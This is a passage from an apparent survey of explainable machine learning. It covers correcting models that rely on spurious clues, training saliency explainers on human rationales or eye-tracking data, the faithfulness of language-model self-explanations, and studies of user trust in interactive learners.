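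Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, achieve a similar correction without gradients. Their method, CAIPI, works in a loop:

1. The program picks an example that should be informative for the model, often one it is unsure about.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the highlighted parts that should not matter.
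4. The program makes copies of the example in which it changes those parts but keeps the label, then retrains the model with the copies included.

If a person marks the snow behind a wolf as irrelevant, the model then trains on copies of the picture with other backgrounds, all labelled "wolf". Teso and Kersting tested this method on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in the corner. Accuracy on test pictures with random patches rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy per picture and to 85% with three. Their simulated annotator never missed an error or made one, so real corrections may work less well.

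### A plant-disease model that used the background

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) corrected a network that relied on an accidental clue in its data. The network used images that record many wavelengths of light to detect a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Its balanced accuracy was 99%, which seemed too good for such a hard task. Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected leaves it focused on the agar, the jelly under the leaf, which reflected light differently beneath infected discs.

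A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network with the penalty from Ross and colleagues, but applied it to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. The new maps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots.

They had no images without the misleading agar, so they replaced the background in the test images with an average colour. The table compares accuracy in the tests where the clue no longer worked:

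| Test | Ordinary training | Training with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: digits, random patch | 55% | About 96% |
| Teso and Kersting: clothing, random patch | 48% | 82% to 85% |
| Schramowski and colleagues: leaves, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Schramowski and colleagues: leaves, average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The leaf results depend on the replacement colour, probably because an unfamiliar background can itself cause errors. The corrected network's accuracy also fell from 95% on the original images to 87% or 82% when the background changed, so it may still have relied on the background to some extent.

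Corrections can lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the clue still predicts the label. The leaf network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. In a set of photographs where many horse pictures carried a source tag, a similar correction lowered accuracy from 78% to 73%. The correction can also fail. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties of many strengths on ordinary colour images of the leaves and never got the network to ignore the background fully.

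The biologist could rule out the agar without knowing which parts of a leaf reveal the disease. About half of the infected samples had no visible spots, but the corrected network could still classify them. Training it to match an outline of the visible spots would have been riskier, because early signs of disease may lie elsewhere. The melanoma model in the reader study had this more demanding kind of target: its training kept the maps close to regions that dermatologists had marked.

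### Training the explainer on human attention

*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) modifies Grad-CAM so that its maps resemble records of where people look. The method leaves the model unchanged.

For image classification, they used eye-tracking data from people who either named the object in a picture or explained why it belonged to its class. For object detection, in which a model must find every object in a scene, they recorded people's eye movements during searches for vehicles in driving scenes. They then blurred the points where people's eyes had rested to make a human attention map for each picture.

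The explainer takes two things from the fixed model: the feature maps $A^k$ and the gradients of the output $y$ with respect to them. It then computes a saliency map as follows:

1. It multiplies the positive and negative values of the gradients by separate learned numbers, and does the same for the feature maps. Ordinary Grad-CAM has no such adjustable numbers.
2. It blurs the scaled gradients, with a learned width and strength.
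3. It multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero.
4. For object detection, it divides each object's map by its total, so that large objects don't dominate, and adds the maps together.
5. It blurs the final map, again with a learned width and strength.

Writing $\varphi$ for the scaling, $G$ for the blurring and $\odot$ for cell-by-cell multiplication, the map for a single object, before the division in step 4, is

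$$S = G_2 * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \big( G_1 * \varphi_1(\partial y / \partial A^k) \big) \odot \varphi_2(A^k) \Big)$$

Training adjusts only eight numbers, four for scaling and four for blurring. The loss is one minus the correlation between the saliency map and the human attention map, plus the mean squared difference between the two maps.

For the two image classifiers, the correlation with human attention rose in every case, to above 0.7 with data from people who were explaining. Faithfulness fell slightly in most cases. For the two object detectors, both generally improved. Higher is better in every column:

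| Detector and explainer | Correlation with human attention | Faithfulness: insertion | Faithfulness: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, without the learned steps | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| YOLO, trained explainer | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.566 |
| Faster R-CNN, without the learned steps | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained explainer | 0.72 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

Liu and colleagues discount the one decline, in Faster R-CNN's deletion score, because that detector's patchy maps distort the deletion test. They may be right, but discounting that score leaves only one usable faithfulness test for this detector.

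They explain the difference between tasks by comparing the models with people. Human attention maps scored lower on faithfulness than Grad-CAM for the classifiers, but higher than existing methods in most tests of the detectors. Detectors and people may therefore use similar features, which the existing methods captured poorly.

Some of the improvement comes from the learned blurring, which alone gave the detectors insertion scores of 0.081 and 0.132, about as high as with the full method. Human attention seems to have helped mainly as a guide to how much to blur.

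The human maps scored high even though they contain no information about the detector, which also shows a weakness in the tests. A detector needs the pixels of a car to find it, so any map that covers the cars will score fairly well. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the new maps raised trust.

### Training the model and explainer together

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train a text classifier and an extractor, a model that chooses which words to highlight. The loss combines accuracy, faithfulness and agreement with human rationales:

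$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The weights $\alpha$ set the balance. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's usual loss, and $L_{\text{plaus}}$ compares the extractor's score for each word with the annotators' marks. The other two terms turn comprehensiveness and sufficiency into training targets. If $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on a given text and $A$ is the set of highlighted words, then

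$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\; \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus A)\big) + m$$

Suppose $m = 1$ and the classifier's loss is 0.1 on the full text and 0.6 without the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness loss is then 0.5. It reaches zero when deleting the words raises the classifier's loss by 1 or more. The sufficiency loss works similarly, but falls as the classifier does better on the highlighted words alone.

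UNIREX trains an extractor to highlight what people mark and a classifier to depend on what the extractor highlights. In one version, the two share most of their parameters, so every loss term affects both.

The next table gives results for sentences from film reviews. Chan and colleagues trained the classifier for faithfulness in all four rows, and also for agreement with annotations in the last two.

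| Source of highlights | Agreement (area under precision-recall curve) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales themselves | 1.00 | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Separate extractor | 0.86 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| Extractor sharing parameters | 0.83 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |

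Human rationales match the annotations perfectly by definition, but they were less faithful than integrated gradients, even after training that encouraged the classifier to rely on them. The trained extractors agreed with the annotations much more than integrated gradients did, with no visible loss of faithfulness or accuracy. The differences in comprehensiveness are small compared with the variation between training runs.

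Chan and colleagues trained an extractor for agreement without the faithfulness terms. Averaged over five datasets, it had the best agreement and accuracy among the methods trained on rationales, but the worst faithfulness. Giving the extractor a larger final stage raised agreement from 0.83 to 0.85 but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154. Methods that let the classifier see only the highlighted words tended to be faithful but less accurate.

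An extractor of this kind is a full language model, so it can learn that people mark "terrible" in a film review without learning anything about the classifier. Liu and colleagues' explainer, by contrast, has only eight adjustable parameters and must build its map from the activity of the model it explains. The more freely an explainer can imitate annotators, the less its agreement score reveals about the model it explains.

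### When human-like highlights misled people

Chan and colleagues also showed five people 50 sentences with highlights and asked them to guess which label the model had chosen. People guessed correctly 83.6% of the time with highlights from UNIREX's separate extractor. With highlights from A2R+P, another method that trains on human rationales, they were correct only 41.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels.

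A2R+P's highlights agreed well with human rationales, but its classifier often predicted the wrong label. When it did, the highlights supported the correct label instead. Even so, people were slightly more confident in their guesses with A2R+P than with any other trained method.

The mismatch comes from training on human rationales, which support the correct label even when the model predicts a different one. The study was small, the five people often disagreed, and none of them rated their trust in the model, but it shows that training for agreement with annotations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

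### Language models that explain themselves

Newer language models can write their own explanations, so developers have to choose which explanations to reward in training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) criticises an earlier method that rewards an explanation when a second model can use it to predict the correct label. This reward favours explanations that support the correct answer, whether or not they describe how the first model reached its own answer.

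Models can also be trained for faithfulness instead of agreement with annotations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models on constructed explanations that score higher on faithfulness tests than the models' original explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attributions to train models so that the parts of the input that influence a decision also influence its explanation.

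Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations sampled from the last study. Explanations from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3, and those from the retrained models averaged 2.88. The original ratings left little room for improvement, and readers can't see which parts of the input influenced an explanation. A gain in faithfulness may therefore leave plausibility unchanged.

### Checking what the training changed

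The simplest check is to remove the misleading clue and measure accuracy again. Suppose the zebra network correctly classifies 95% of zebras on grass and 55% of zebras on concrete. If retraining has made it rely on the animal, its accuracy on concrete should rise, perhaps to 90%. Training only the explainer changes neither figure, because the network's predictions stay the same.

| | Training the model | Training the explainer |
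|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Can change | Stay the same |
| Possible meaning of higher agreement | The model relies less on the wrong features | The explainer imitates annotators better, or shows the model's reliance on annotated features more clearly |
| Most useful check | Accuracy with the misleading clue removed | Faithfulness on new inputs, by a test not used in training |

Retraining needs this check because a map can improve while the model still uses the clue. The gradient penalty makes the model less sensitive to small changes in a feature. But a model's output can depend on a feature and still be flat around a particular input, like the function in the introduction to integrated gradients. The recovered accuracy on digits with random patches is therefore much better evidence than the improved maps that the model no longer uses the clue.

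The check works only for clues that someone suspects. A network that stops relying on grass may switch to the photographer's watermark and still pass the test on photos with concrete backgrounds. Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for using the features that earlier ones relied on most, and letting an expert choose among them. On the digits with grey patches, the second model in the series recovered normal accuracy without any annotations.

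A trained explainer should be tested for faithfulness with a measure other than its training target, since a method can learn to score well on the measure it was trained on. When Chan and colleagues trained only for comprehensiveness, that score rose to 0.350, but sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.310, far worse than the 0.113 they got by training for both.

UNIREX's faithfulness scores are less independent because its loss includes the same two measures used to compute them. Its separate extractor still scored well on five datasets it had not trained on, including ones for hate speech and irony. Liu and colleagues trained their explainer only for similarity to human attention, so their faithfulness tests were separate from the training target. The explainer also had the best faithfulness scores on 5,000 COCO images that they had not used to fit it.

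According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a deletion test that masks part of an input is valid only if the model saw masked inputs during training, since otherwise the model may be reacting to strange text. UNIREX trains its classifier on texts with words removed, which makes the test fairer but also makes the scores less independent.

These checks are necessary because experiments have produced explanations that look acceptable for models that rely on features people would reject. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive explanations can hide such faults.

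### Watching a model learn the right rule

Teso and Kersting suggest that people will trust a model more if they can see and correct its reasons. To test part of this idea, they showed 17 students a simulated model learning to classify tiny black-and-white pictures. The students knew the rule that a picture is positive if both top corners are white. They watched the same five predictions in three versions: without explanations, with highlights that settled on the two corners, and with highlights that never settled there.

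| Students who | No highlights | Right highlights | Wrong highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model had learned to classify correctly | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Believed it had learned the right rule | 6 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Wanted to test it on ten more pictures | 14 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

The correct highlights seem to have strengthened students' belief in the rule. But each student saw all three versions, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The highlights also showed the rule, so the second question partly tested whether students could read the highlights.

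Schramowski and colleagues repeated the study with 106 people, each of whom saw only one version, and used a standard trust questionnaire. The simulated model improved from 50% to 100% accuracy over 30 pictures. People who saw highlights for a wrong rule reported less trust than people who saw no highlights (p = 0.0016) or highlights for the right rule (p = 0.0003). The latter two groups did not differ significantly in trust.

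This is the same asymmetry as in the cat-and-dog experiment, but here the distrust was reasonable. A model that relies on two pixels in the top right will fail on pictures where those pixels are white and the top left corner is black, even if it has made no mistakes so far.

### Correcting the highlights oneself

Participants in both studies only watched, so the results can't show how correcting an explanation affects trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that giving corrective feedback to an object-detection system lowered users' trust and perceived accuracy, even when the system improved in response.

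Their expanded 2026 study supports this less clearly than its abstract suggests. In the experiment with misplaced boxes, people who corrected the boxes and people who only judged the answers did not differ significantly in trust or perceived accuracy. However, those who corrected boxes thought the system had got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

In two further experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues let people correct attributions instead of boxes. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. Some participants replaced these with words they thought more relevant, some only corrected the label and rated the words, and others gave no feedback to the system. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, either among 144 online workers or among 94 computing students.

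Participants in all groups thought the classifier became more accurate from round to round, though it never changed. The students also rated the words it highlighted as more relevant by the end. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people had adjusted to the system's way of reasoning. If so, a model's reasons can seem to fit a person's better because the person has changed.

In these experiments, the classifier did not learn from the corrections, which is the most important step in interactive training. A fuller test would let people correct the highlights, then retrain the model for half the participants and only the explainer for the other half. Both groups would then see highlights on the right words, but only the first group's model could have improved. If trust rose equally in both groups, it would depend on the highlights rather than the model's reliability.
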